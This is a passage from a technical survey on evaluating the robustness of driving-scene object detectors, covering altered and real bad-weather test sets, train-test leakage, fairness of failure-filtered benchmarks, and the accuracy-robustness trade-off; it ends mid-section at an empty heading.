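Results on altered scenes can look more impressive. *DILLEMA* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite an image's caption and a diffusion model to generate the matching picture. It produced 10,000 test cases from the driving dataset SHIFT. Retraining on its test cases improved robustness by up to 52.27%. If the training and test pictures come from the same generator, part of the gain may be adaptation to that generator, as with VATLD's traffic lights.

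Tests on real bad weather avoid this problem. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) describes work by Rothmeier and colleagues, who used Midjourney, a commercial image generator, to create driving scenes in bad weather. Training on these images improved detection in real photographs of bad weather, while training on simple weather overlays helped little and sometimes made detection worse.

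## Real images on which detectors fail

A tester can also use real images, either by searching existing recordings for ones on which detectors fail or by sending cars out to record in bad conditions. These images are certain to be realistic, but the tester can't choose what makes each one difficult, and collecting them takes a lot of work. Much of that work would be unnecessary if scores on altered images reliably predicted scores on real ones. So far there is little evidence that they do, and most of it comes from segmentation.

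### CODA: unusual objects on the road

In *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) searched three driving datasets for corner cases, which they define as unfamiliar objects that block, or are about to block, a path the car could take. An object is unfamiliar if it belongs to a class that driving datasets usually leave out, such as dogs or strollers, or if it is an odd example of a common class, such as an overturned truck.

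Most of the scenes come from ONCE, a Chinese dataset of about a million scenes. To avoid looking through all of them, the researchers built a filter that uses the camera image and lidar data:

1. The program removes the lidar points on the ground and groups the rest into objects.
2. It draws a box around each object in the camera image, leaving out very small and very distant ones.
3. A segmentation network labels the pixels, and the program discards boxes with a large share of background, such as road, buildings or vegetation.
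4. A detector looks for common objects, and the program discards boxes that overlap with any it finds. A car or cyclist gets through this step only if the detector missed it or placed its box badly.

About 10% of the scenes still had a candidate. People reviewed these and kept 1,057, roughly 0.1% of the original million. The researchers also hand-picked 309 scenes from KITTI and 134 from nuScenes, starting from uncommon objects that those datasets already label. One annotator named each object and corrected its box, and two others checked the result. The finished set has 1,500 scenes with 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes, most of them traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment. Li and colleagues later added 8,711 scenes.

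The 0.1% figure doesn't measure how common corner cases are, because the filter misses many of them. Li and colleagues tested it on the KITTI scenes, where people had found the objects without using it. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, it recovered 45% of the large objects and 24% of the medium-sized ones. Annotators never saw the ONCE scenes in which it found nothing. The background step may cause some of the misses, since a segmentation network trained without a class for loose tyres may label one as road.

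### How detectors score on CODA

CODA labels only the corner cases, so a correct detection of an ordinary car would count as a false positive. Li and colleagues therefore report average recall instead of AP. Average recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

The table compares average recall on each detector's usual test data with average recall on CODA. For "all corner cases", a box counts regardless of the class the detector assigns it. "Common" covers pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and "novel" covers everything else.

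| Detector | Training data | Usual test data | All corner cases | Common | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | SODA10M | 51.6 | 8.3 | 27.2 | – |
| Deformable DETR | SODA10M | 49.4 | 7.2 | 34.6 | – |
| RetinaNet | BDD100K | 40.4 | 12.8 | 27.5 | 9.7 |
| Cascade R-CNN, Swin backbone | BDD100K | 43.5 | 9.9 | 31.0 | 6.5 |
| Sparse R-CNN | Waymo | 49.8 | 10.1 | 29.5 | 7.6 |
| Cascade R-CNN, Swin backbone | Waymo | 49.0 | 5.4 | 21.8 | 4.3 |

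Li and colleagues describe the losses as 30% to 50%, but they mean percentage points. Cascade R-CNN fell from 51.6 to 8.3, a drop of 43.3 points, or 84% of its original score.

Much of this loss has little to do with robustness. More than 90% of the labelled objects belong to novel classes, such as traffic cones and dogs, which the SODA10M detectors were not trained to report. This gap is still serious for a carmaker, because the car has to avoid these objects, but the remedy is to label more classes. A robustness failure is different, as when a detector trained on traffic lights misses a darkened one.

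The scores for common classes are closer to a test of robustness. They are also low, averaging more than 21 points below the scores on the usual test data, though they come from fewer than 600 objects. Some of the drop must come from new cities and cameras, since the detectors were trained on other datasets. Scoring the ordinary cars in the same images would have shown how much, but CODA has no labels for them.

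Detectors that return many boxes also have an advantage on recall, because false detections do not lower the score. RetinaNet trained on SODA10M has a recall of 11.9, compared with 8.3 for Cascade R-CNN, but it returns an average of 86 boxes per image, compared with 21. When each detector may return only ten boxes, they score 5.4 and 5.5 respectively. A drawback of this limit is that ordinary cars on a busy street can use up all ten boxes.

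Li and colleagues also tested ORE, which is built on Faster R-CNN and designed to report unfamiliar objects as "unknown". ORE reached 8.3, compared with 6.8 for Faster R-CNN. However, according to the appendix, they fitted ORE's rule for recognising unknown objects partly on CODA, so its small lead may come from having used the test images.

### Natural Adversarial Objects: confident mistakes

CODA includes objects mainly for being unusual and in the vehicle's way. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (Lau, Kim and colleagues, 2021) instead collects everyday photographs on which a detector was confidently wrong. Lau, Kim and colleagues ran a COCO-trained EfficientDet-D7 on OpenImages, a public collection of about 1.9 million labelled pictures. A picture became a candidate if the detector, with a confidence above 0.8, reported an object where the labels had none or misclassified a labelled object.

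This produced 43,860 candidates. Five people then checked that each image had the right class label and that the object was clear, unobstructed and not just a drawing or a picture on a billboard. Only 7,934 images, or 18%, passed. The rest had wrong labels or objects that were hard to judge, so without this check the set would have consisted mostly of doubtful failures. Annotators then drew boxes around every object in COCO's 80 classes.

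The table gives mAP for six of the seven detectors the researchers tested. The last column excludes detections on objects outside COCO's classes, such as a shark misclassified as an aeroplane.

| Detector | COCO | Natural Adversarial Objects | Without objects outside COCO's classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D7 | 53.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 25.4 |
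| RetinaNet | 39.2 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |

EfficientDet-D7 loses 74.5% of its mAP on the new images. In the last column its loss is 50%, about a third smaller. The new images also contain far fewer objects than COCO's validation set, about 1.3 each compared with 7.4, so each false detection lowers precision more. A detector that found every object but added one false box per image would have a precision of 88% on COCO and 56% on the new images. The 74.5% therefore overstates how much worse the detector is at recognising objects.

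Lau and colleagues conclude that newer detectors are no more robust than older ones, because Faster R-CNN does about as well as EfficientDet-D7 on the difficult images. This comparison is limited evidence because the images were difficult for EfficientDet-D7 by design. Their Faster R-CNN is also unusually weak, scoring 21.2 on COCO compared with 36.3 for the one Michaelis and colleagues tested. Mask R-CNN is better evidence for the conclusion because it scores 15.5 points lower than EfficientDet-D7 on COCO but 1.6 points higher on the difficult images.

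To find the cause of the mistakes, Lau and colleagues swapped patches inside an object's box until its shape was barely recognisable, but the detector's confidence fell only modestly. Replacing the background also had little effect. The detectors seem to rely on local texture and ignore evidence that a person would use, such as the "aeroplane" being under water. If so, training that discourages reliance on texture, such as training on Michaelis and colleagues' stylised images, might help here too, but Lau and colleagues didn't test this.

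Lau and colleagues left out missed objects when choosing images because misses were so common, especially in crowded scenes. This limitation matters for driving, where overlooking a pedestrian is usually worse than mistaking one animal for another.

### What a tester gives up

Annotators label real images as they are, so label preservation isn't an issue. But a real image has no original to compare it with. If a detector misses a stroller in CODA, the cause may be the unfamiliar object, its position, the lighting or the camera. In contrast, Jain and colleagues knew what had changed when the detector failed after they turned a car in a rendered scene.

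*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) recovers some of this control for weather and darkness, which CODA barely covers (4% of its scenes are rainy and 9% are at night). The researchers drove through Switzerland and recorded images in fog, rain, snow or darkness, with only one of these conditions at a time. They drove the same routes on clear days and used GPS to match each difficult image with a clear one from almost the same spot. The set has 4,006 difficult images, about 1,000 for each condition.

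The clear images also improve the labels. An annotator first labels only what is certain in the difficult image, then uses the clear image and the original video to fill in what fog or darkness hides. The final labels mark the areas that were unclear at first, so an evaluator can separate mistakes on visible objects from mistakes on objects nobody could have recognised in that image.

The paired images differ in more than the weather. Different cars were on the road the second time, and the camera was behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it on clear days. Some of the difference between two matched images may therefore come from the windscreen.

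Collecting and labelling real bad-weather images takes a long time. Labelling one ACDC image took 3.3 hours on average, or about 13,200 hours for the whole set. Boxes are quicker to draw than pixel labels, but someone still has to find the right weather. Foggy Driving, an earlier set of photographs in real fog, has 101 images, and *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes real bad-weather test sets as still relatively small.

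### Detectors in real fog and at night

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* used ACDC to test five detectors trained only on clear daytime scenes from BDD100K. Compared with clear BDD100K scenes, their mAP fell by 50% to 63% at night, 19% to 35% in rain and 16% to 24% in snow. In fog, it fell by at most 3%. (The rain figures are less certain, because the study counts 1,661 rainy images and ACDC's makers describe only 1,000.)

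The scores for Faster R-CNN show that the near-zero loss in fog is misleading. The table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with the number of labelled objects in brackets.

| Class | Clear | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.756 (39,711) | 0.760 (2,134) | 0.566 (2,000) |
| Bus | 0.508 (754) | 0.582 (23) | 0.102 (57) |
| Truck | 0.479 (2,205) | 0.609 (401) | 0.131 (22) |
| Person | 0.495 (4,242) | 0.448 (238) | 0.312 (829) |
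| Mean | 0.559 | 0.600 | 0.278 |

AP for trucks rose by 0.13 in fog. Fog doesn't make trucks easier to see, so the Swiss scenes were probably easier than the American ones, which would hide some of the harm from fog. AP for people fell in fog for all five detectors, by 9% to 13%, but gains for buses and trucks offset this in Faster R-CNN's mean. A quarter of that mean depends on 23 buses. Small numbers also affect the night result, where 22 trucks and 57 buses account for most of the drop. AP for cars, which is based on far more data, fell by 25% at night.

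ACDC's clear images of the same places would have been a better baseline than BDD100K, provided that someone drew boxes on them.

### Do scores on simulated weather predict scores in real weather?

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared synthetic and real-world corruptions directly in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, but for semantic segmentation rather than detection. They tested models trained on Cityscapes, covering 26 combinations of architecture and backbone, from the early U-Net to the recent Mask2Former and InternImage. They scored each model on ACDC and on the 15 computed corruptions of Cityscapes-C at the middle severity, using the IoU between predicted and true areas, averaged over classes (mean IoU).

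They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means the models' scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

| Simulated condition | Real condition in ACDC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | All four conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
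| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A model's lowest score across the corruptions predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its mean score did. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions can reliably stand in for real ones when comparing models overall, though not for every condition.

The results for single conditions are hard to interpret. The brightness corruption makes pictures brighter, so its poor match with night is unsurprising. None of the 15 corruptions simulates rain. The frost corruption seems to predict performance in real fog better than the fog corruption does, but this could be chance. Even if the 26 models were independent, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0 to 0.65 for fog and from 0.4 to 0.85 for frost. Many of the models share a design, so the real uncertainty is larger.

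The overall correlation of 0.759 may also arise simply because better models tend to score higher on everything, even if the simulated weather contributes nothing. Agnihotri and colleagues don't report how well clean Cityscapes scores predict ACDC scores. If clean scores predict them equally well, a developer could rank the models without any corruptions. The researchers also used only one severity level and correlated the scores themselves, not each model's drop in score.

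### The right order with the wrong losses

An invented example with three detectors shows why the last point matters:

| Detector | AP, clear | AP, simulated fog | AP, real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 26 |
| B | 45 | 35 | 18 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 10 |

Scores in simulated fog rank the detectors correctly and have a correlation of exactly 1 with scores in real fog. But every detector loses 10 points in simulated fog and between 24 and 30 in real fog. If a carmaker required an AP of at least 30 in fog, all three would pass the simulated test but fall short in real fog. They also look equally robust in simulated fog, although C loses the most in real fog. Scores in clear weather also have a correlation of 1 with scores in real fog, so the simulation didn't improve the ranking in this case.

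Michaelis and colleagues report that better detector results on simulated corruptions go along with more robustness to real bad weather. But adding stylised training images helped far more on the simulated corruptions than in real snow or at night, so the simulated test overstated the improvement in real conditions.

### The missing comparison for detectors

No study appears to have made the comparison for detectors that Agnihotri and colleagues made for segmentation models. Michaelis and colleagues evaluated one way of training rather than ranking many detectors. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* repeats the comparison with ACDC for segmentation but lists as a limitation that it did not test its 61 detectors under real conditions. For the multi-camera detectors in RoboBEV, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* checks whether the corrupted images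 have realistic pixel values and whether training on them helps in new conditions.

Realistic pixel values are not enough to show that a test ranks detectors correctly. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts its simulated rain and snow to match real photographs on selected visual statistics, but cautions that this doesn't test whether rankings carry over to real weather.

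Even less is known about scenes found by searching for failures, because Agnihotri and colleagues used only preset corruptions. Mütze and colleagues showed that some street scenes are hard for detectors with both generated and real objects, but they did not show that the generated set would rank detectors correctly.

Researchers could fill much of the gap with existing data by scoring a few dozen detectors on clear images, on the same images with simulated weather, and on ACDC's matched clear and difficult images, after adding any missing bounding boxes. Correlating the drops in score in simulated and real weather, as well as the scores themselves, would show whether tests in simulated weather measure anything about robustness that tests on clear images don't.

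## How to split altered scenes between training and testing

Real images of fog or low sun are scarce, so developers who retrain a detector on altered scenes usually test it on other altered scenes. If the training data contain information about the test scenes that the detector wouldn't have on the road, the test score will be too high. This problem is known as leakage. Altered scenes can leak in more ways than recorded ones, because a detector can learn the peculiarities of each scene's original recording, its object, the type of change or the program that made the change.

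### What a split has to keep apart

A log is one continuous recording from one vehicle, and many of its frames look nearly alike. If a developer alters frames from 100 logs and assigns them to training or testing at random, almost every test frame will have a similar frame in the training set, showing the same buildings and parked cars. A detector that has partly memorised these streets will score well, and the developer may wrongly conclude that it would do as well on new streets. All frames from a log and their altered versions therefore belong on the same side of the split, as do logs of the same road from different days. The same rule applies to earlier training. Two of the models in RoboBEV did not meet it because they started from a network trained on the benchmark's test images.

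Different logs can still show the same physical object, such as a traffic light that the fleet passes every day, and generated scenes often reuse a few 3D models. Dreossi and colleagues, for example, drew the cars in both their training and test pictures from the same 36 models. If the detector has only become better at finding those 36, the developer may wrongly conclude that it has become better at finding cars in general.

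When training and test scenes share a type of change, a detector looks ready for unforeseen conditions even if it is ready only for those it trained on. A developer who wants to know whether training on fog helps in fog can test on fog, as long as the training and test scenes come from separate driving logs. To support a claim about unforeseen conditions, the developer has to test on changes that don't resemble any in the training set, as Mintun and colleagues' experiments showed.

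If the same generator, or scene-altering program, is used for training and testing, a developer may conclude that a detector handles fog when it has only adapted to that program's version of fog. Generators also carry information from their own training data. Shetty and colleagues trained their synthesiser on COCO and used it to repaint objects for detectors of two other datasets, PASCAL VOC and BDD100K. The repainted objects could have improved those detectors simply by exposing them to COCO's objects, so the researchers started all of them, including the controls, from a detector already trained on COCO.

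Developers also need separate data for choosing between detectors. Suppose a developer trains 20 detectors that would each find 70% of altered objects in the long run, and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score almost 74% on average, so a developer who picks that detector and reports its score will overstate its performance by nearly 4 points. A development set prevents this if the developer uses it for every choice and runs the test set only afterwards. Studying test failures to decide what to add to the training data, as in VATLD's distribution-guided retraining, also counts as a choice.

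### Two-second gaps in the traffic-light data

Gou and colleagues made all their altered traffic lights from the dataset's training images and randomly assigned half of them to testing, one light at a time. The training images average about two labelled lights each. If the search succeeded on both lights in an image, there was a 50% chance that one went to training and the other to testing. The retrained detectors were then tested on a scene they had also been trained on.

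Neighbouring images add to the overlap between the training and testing halves. According to Bosch, annotators labelled about one training image for every two seconds of driving. A car at 50 km/h covers 28 metres in that time, so a light that becomes visible at 110 metres appears in about four images. If the search altered all four, the chance that a test view has at least one other view of the same light in the training half is 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%. A car waiting at a red light for half a minute would produce about 15 nearly identical images, and the dataset includes stop-and-go traffic.

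The frames of the separate test video are much closer together. Behrendt and colleagues labelled them at 15.6 per second, so the 8,334 frames cover only about nine minutes, and a car at 50 km/h moves less than a metre between them. If this video were split at random, nearly every test frame would have a near-copy in the training set. Gou and colleagues avoided this by using the whole video only to measure natural accuracy. Because the video comes from a different road and time, the overlap affects only their adversarial scores.

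The retraining data also included all the original training images, including the unaltered version of every adversarial test scene. The base detector had trained on these images too. To keep the test scenes out of training, the researchers would have had to split the altered lights by log, remove the original images of the test logs, and train a new base detector without them.

The source of the 1,242 extra examples for expert-guided retraining is also unclear. Gou and colleagues created as many as five new versions of each dark, ambiguous light, but don't say whether they excluded lights in the test half. If they didn't, the expert-guided detector trained on other altered versions of some test lights, which could explain part of its lead on the adversarial test.

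The study gives no way to calculate how much these overlaps raised the scores, but an earlier result on the same dataset shows that a new recording can be much harder. Behrendt and colleagues trained a small network to classify the colour of a traffic light from a cropped image. Its accuracy was 99.2% on their validation crops but 95.1% on crops from the test video, so its error rate rose about sixfold. They suggest differences in the types of traffic light, the background and the lighting as possible reasons. Most errors involved lights labelled "off", which the network often mistook for background.

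The researchers could have made the adversarial test cleaner with the same dataset by running the search on lights from the test video, which no detector had trained on, and using the results only for testing. The test would still have been imprecise because the nine-minute video contains few different junctions.

### What one detector's failures measure

A test set is unfair if the tester chose its scenes because one detector failed on them, even if training and test data are kept apart. Suppose detectors A and B each fail on 200 of 1,000 altered scenes, and 120 of those scenes are the same. On a test set made only of A's failures, A scores 0% and B scores 40%, although they fail equally often on the full set. A test set made only of B's failures would reverse the result.

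B's score on such a set depends on how much the two detectors' mistakes overlap:

B's score on A's failures = 1 − (scenes where both fail / scenes where A fails)

If B failed on the same 200 scenes as A, it would score 0%. If it failed on 200 other scenes, it would score 100%. In both cases, it would fail on 20% of all 1,000 scenes.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this effect in language models. They used each of 18 models to filter test sets for four language tasks, removing the examples that model found easy. Filtering with stronger models generally produced harder test sets, but the ranking of the tested models changed depending on which model did the filtering. Models built on the same pretrained network as the filtering model did especially badly. Many detectors also share a pretrained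 backbone, so a test set built from one detector's failures may also be unfair to other detectors with the same backbone.

Part of the instability may be noise. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and the scores were so close together that a few answers could change the ranking. The filter also kept a disproportionate share of examples that annotators had disagreed on. Altered objects with doubtful labels are probably overrepresented among a detector's failures too.

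Filtering against one model may also reveal little about another. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports an attempt to remove every legal multiple-choice question that a language model could answer from the options alone. The items were filtered until Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 got only 20.4% right with the question hidden. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, got 51.5% of the same items right.

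The same effect can make retraining look useful when it isn't. If a developer retrains A on its original images in a different order, the new version may still fail on 20% of all scenes, but not exactly the same ones. If it repeats 80% of A's old failures, it scores 20% on the test set where A scored zero, even though it has only replaced some mistakes with others.

### Controls, several detectors and fresh searches

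A control detector can measure this false gain. Like the one Shetty and colleagues trained, it gets the same extra training but no altered scenes. If the control scores 20% on A's old failures and the detector retrained on altered scenes scores 45%, the altered scenes account for 25 of the 45 points gained. A second control, retrained on scenes with random changes, would show how much of those 25 points depends on having searched for failures.

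To compare detectors, a tester can collect failures from several of them. The next table extends the example above with a third detector, C, which also fails on 20% of all scenes. C fails on 120 of the scenes where A fails and 120 of the scenes where B fails, including 100 of the 120 scenes where both A and B fail.

| Test set | Scenes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All altered scenes | 1,000 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
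| A's failures | 200 | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| B's failures | 200 | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Failures of A or B | 280 | 29% | 29% | 50% |

Combining the failures of A and B treats those two equally but makes C look better than both. The tester could instead score each detector on the failures of the other two, which gives all three 50% here. Detectors with the same backbone would still be at a disadvantage, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The simplest solution is to keep all 1,000 scenes, including those that every detector passes. Failures then make up a smaller share of the set, but the scores are fair to all three detectors.

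Failures found before retraining can serve as a fixed test set for comparing successive versions of a detector. To find any new weaknesses, the tester has to repeat the search on the retrained detector, as Dreossi and colleagues did.

Each detector gets different scenes in a fresh search, so the AP values on those scenes aren't comparable. The tester should start every search from the same unaltered scenes, with the same limits and number of queries, and count how many objects the detector still finds at the end. An invented example shows why the number of failures alone is misleading:

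| Result for 1,000 traffic lights | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Found before any change | 700 | 800 |
| Lost during the search | 650 | 680 |
| Still found after the search | 50 | 120 |
| Success rate of the search | 93% | 85% |

The search finds 30 more failures after retraining, even though the detector has improved. The detector now finds 100 lights in the unaltered scenes that it used to miss, so the search has more lights to attack.

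### AdvMTO: keeping only the cones that every detector recognised

Testers can also select scenes that detectors pass. Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this in *AdvMTO* to measure whether three bird's-eye-view detectors miss an adversarial traffic cone added digitally to nuScenes recordings. Their data split is unusually careful. They divided the 700 official training scenes by log, balancing the locations, into 539 for optimisation and 161 for validation. They made their choices on those 161 and kept nuScenes's 150 official validation scenes for the final test.

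Each detector had its own version of the cone, so the results don't depend on a single base detector. But all versions share the same basic design, which appears in every part of the split. The test therefore measures how the results carry over to new scenes, but not to other cones or other kinds of object.

In each of the 150 test scenes, the researchers chose one moment and placed an unaltered cone at three positions, 25 centimetres apart. Of these 450 placements, they kept the 181 where all three detectors recognised the cone with a confidence of at least 0.3. This filter prevents them from counting a cone as lost when the detector had never found it, and it lets them use the same placements for all three detectors.

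Because of the filter, the result also applies only to cones that all three detectors recognise before the change. Suppose a detector recognises 270 of the 450 unaltered cones and loses 90 of the 181 selected ones after the change. It still finds 91 of the selected cones, about half, but its results on the other 89 cones it had recognised are unknown. If it also keeps missing the 180 cones it missed at first, it finds between 91 and 180 of the 450 altered cones, which is 20% to 40% rather than half.

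Any bias could go in either direction. The selected placements are probably easier than average, so detectors may lose fewer cones there than elsewhere. But some cones may have passed the threshold only narrowly, and even a harmless change could push those below it. When the researchers repeated the measurement for one detector, the confidence for one unaltered cone fell below 0.3. The weakest detector also strongly influences the selection, because any cone it misses is excluded for the other two as well. Reporting each detector's results on all 450 placements, with and without the change, would complement the filtered comparison.

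The 181 placements come from only 86 scenes, and two cones 25 centimetres apart provide little more information than one. At a loss rate of 50%, the standard error would be 3.7 percentage points for 181 independent placements but 5.4 for 86. Cui and colleagues account for this by resampling whole scenes when they calculate uncertainty. Their intervals don't reflect variation between repeated optimisation runs, because the main comparisons use one run per variant.

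### Splitting a fleet's recordings

Suppose a carmaker has 1,000 logs from five cities, with 20 labelled frames per log, and wants to retrain a detector on altered scenes. It first groups logs that share a stretch of road, then assigns whole groups to the four parts below so that each part has a similar mix of cities and times of day.

| Part | Logs | Frames | Changes | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
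| Training | 600 | 12,000 | fog, darkness, vehicle colour | 1 |
| Development | 150 | 3,000 | the same, plus rain | 1 |
| Fixed test | 125 | 2,500 | fog, darkness, vehicle colour, sun glare | 1 and 2 |
| Freshly searched test | 125 | 2,500 | fog, darkness, vehicle colour, sun glare | 1 and 2 |

Generator 1 is trained only on the training logs, and generator 2 is a different program that was not trained on any of the carmaker's recordings. If the scenes contain inserted vehicles, each part of the split uses different 3D models. Developers use the development set to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. It includes rain so that they notice early if the detector improves only on the changes it trained on.

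For the fixed test, the carmaker applies random changes to every frame and adds a separate group of failures found against three detectors with different backbones. People check the labels, and the set then stays the same for later versions. The carmaker trains two detectors from the same starting point and for the same time, one with altered scenes and a control without them. Their recall on the randomly changed scenes might look like this:

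| Change | Generator | Control | Retrained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1 | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Fog | 2 | 61% | 72% | 11 points |
| Sun glare | 1 | 58% | 65% | 7 points |
| Sun glare | 2 | 59% | 62% | 3 points |

Without the second generator, the carmaker would have reported a gain of 20 points in fog. The gain of 11 points measured with the second generator is a better estimate, because the detector can't have adapted to that generator's flaws, though only tests in real fog can confirm it. The gain for sun glare, which wasn't in the training data, is 3 points with the second generator. If the gain varies between logs with a standard deviation of 20 points, its standard error over 125 logs is 1.8 points, so the 3-point gain could be due to chance.

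The carmaker leaves the last 125 logs untouched until both detectors are final. It then runs the same search against each detector and counts the objects that detector still finds. If developers study the new failures and use them for retraining, those logs become training data, and the next version needs a new search on newly recorded logs.

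## How to use natural and adversarial scores together

Once the test data are properly split, a developer has two kinds of score for each detector, one from recorded images and one from altered images. Retraining may raise one and lower the other, or one detector may score higher on recorded images and another on altered ones. The weight each score deserves depends on how the testers made the altered scenes and on which mistakes would endanger a moving car.

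### What retraining did to both scores

The table shows one study from each of the seven cases. Each arrow points from the score of a detector trained without altered images to the score of one trained with them. Scores are AP or mAP out of 100 and can be compared only within a row.

| Study | What differed from ordinary images | How testers chose the changes or images | How they checked labels | Natural score | Altered score |
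|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michaelis and colleagues | noise, blur, weather, digital faults | fixed in advance | reused the labels, as objects stay in place | 36.4 → 36.3 | 12.2 → 17.2 |
| Gou and colleagues | traits of one traffic light | search using the detector's confidence | no check described | 63.7 → 69.1 | 43.6 → 63.5 |
| Jain and colleagues | position, orientation and shape of cars | search using gradients | three people looked at images | 86.0 → 84.7 (mixed training) or 79.1 (altered scenes only) | 57.8 → 72.8 or 72.6 |
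| Shetty and colleagues | colour and texture, sometimes position | search using gradients | judges accepted 93% of labels | 46.2 → 47.1 | not reported after retraining |
| Wang and colleagues | camera alignment, colour, blur | search using the detector's output | limits on each change | no retraining | no retraining |
| Mozumder and colleagues | features named in words | failures suggested the next feature | automatic checks, some by hand | no retraining | no retraining |
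| Lau and colleagues | unaltered but difficult photographs | confident mistakes of one detector | people checked and relabelled images | no retraining | no retraining |

(The traffic-light scores are the recomputed means over green, yellow and red. The 46.2 for repainted objects belongs to the control detector.)

Only three of the studies measured both scores after retraining. The altered score rose by 5 to 20 points in all three. The natural score barely changed for the street photographs, rose for the traffic lights and fell for SqueezeDet. The rise for traffic lights came entirely from yellow lights, and SqueezeDet's drop depended on the training mix. For repainted objects, the natural score rose only when the search stayed close to real appearances.

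Training on altered scenes therefore doesn't have to reduce natural accuracy much. However, the gains for traffic lights and SqueezeDet seem to be on scenes found before retraining, so they don't show that a detector can become robust in general without losing accuracy. A detector that has only learned to handle its old failures may lose little accuracy because it hasn't changed much. Making it withstand a new search could reduce natural accuracy more.

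### The argument over a trade-off

Many researchers expect robustness to reduce accuracy. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, write that hardening a model generally makes it slower and less accurate on clean data. One reason is that a cue can be useful on ordinary data but fragile. Suppose nearly all fire engines in a region are red. A detector that relies on colour might find 95 of 100 in natural images but miss most repainted ones. After training on repainted fire engines, it might find 92 of 100 whatever their colour. The three it no longer finds in the natural images are distant ones, too blurred to recognise by shape.

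The argument against a trade-off is that a fire engine has the same correct label in both sets of images, so a detector can be right on both. A large enough network could use colour when it helps and shape when it doesn't. Altered scenes can also supply conditions that are rare in the training data but present in the natural test set, such as the yellow traffic lights.

Some of the most detailed recent measurements on detectors use pixel perturbations of everyday photographs. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a COCO-trained YOLOv3 on PASCAL VOC images altered by different attacks. EBAD is designed to make the detector misclassify objects, while OSFD disturbs both their classes and their boxes. The table gives mAP.

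| Images used for fine-tuning | Unaltered test | Mild EBAD | Strong EBAD | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 75.8 | 22.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 |
| Unaltered | 75.8 | 48.7 | 28.1 | 8.3 |
| Mild EBAD | 75.4 | 70.1 | 39.3 | 36.9 |
| Strong EBAD | 68.7 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 73.6 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% strong EBAD | 73.0 | 73.5 | 64.8 | 68.9 |

Every detector trained on attacked images lost some natural accuracy, and stronger EBAD images reduced it more than mild ones. But the loss for a given level of robustness depends on the training images. The detector trained on the mixture is 4.3 points more accurate on unaltered images than the one trained on strong EBAD, almost as robust to strong EBAD and far more robust to OSFD. A developer who had tried only strong EBAD would have overestimated how much natural accuracy a detector must lose to become robust.

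Fine-tuning on unaltered images more than doubled the score under mild EBAD without lowering natural accuracy. Winter and colleagues attribute the gain to training images that more closely resemble the test images. But if the attacked test images were tailored to the detector as it was before fine-tuning, any further training would also have helped it avoid some of its old mistakes.

Winter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on attacked images only, because adding unaltered images recovered little natural accuracy and greatly reduced robustness. In Jain and colleagues' results for re-rendered cars, however, adding unaltered scenes recovered more than 5 points of natural accuracy without reducing robustness. The best mix seems to depend on the data and the kind of change, so developers have to test different mixes on their own detector.

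### Why an average of the two scores misleads

It is tempting to average the two scores and pick the detector with the higher result. But the adversarial score depends on how hard the tester searched, as an invented example shows:

| Score | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 60 | 56 |
| Adversarial, 100 queries per scene | 30 | 36 |
| Average | 45 | 46 |
| Adversarial, 2,000 queries per scene | 16 | 18 |
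| Average | 38 | 37 |

Detector B has the higher combined score with the small search budget and detector A has the higher one with the large budget, even though the detectors are the same and B is more robust in both tests. The longer search pushed both adversarial scores towards zero, which shrank B's adversarial lead until A's lead on the natural score outweighed it.

Weighting the natural and adversarial scores equally has no justification. Only the natural score reflects how often conditions occur, so their average doesn't measure performance under any real mix of driving conditions. Averaging also lets a gain on ordinary parked cars cancel a loss on pedestrians in low sun.

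A developer can instead set a minimum score for each condition in which the car will drive, reject detectors that score below any of these minimums, and choose among the rest by natural accuracy.

### What a test report should contain

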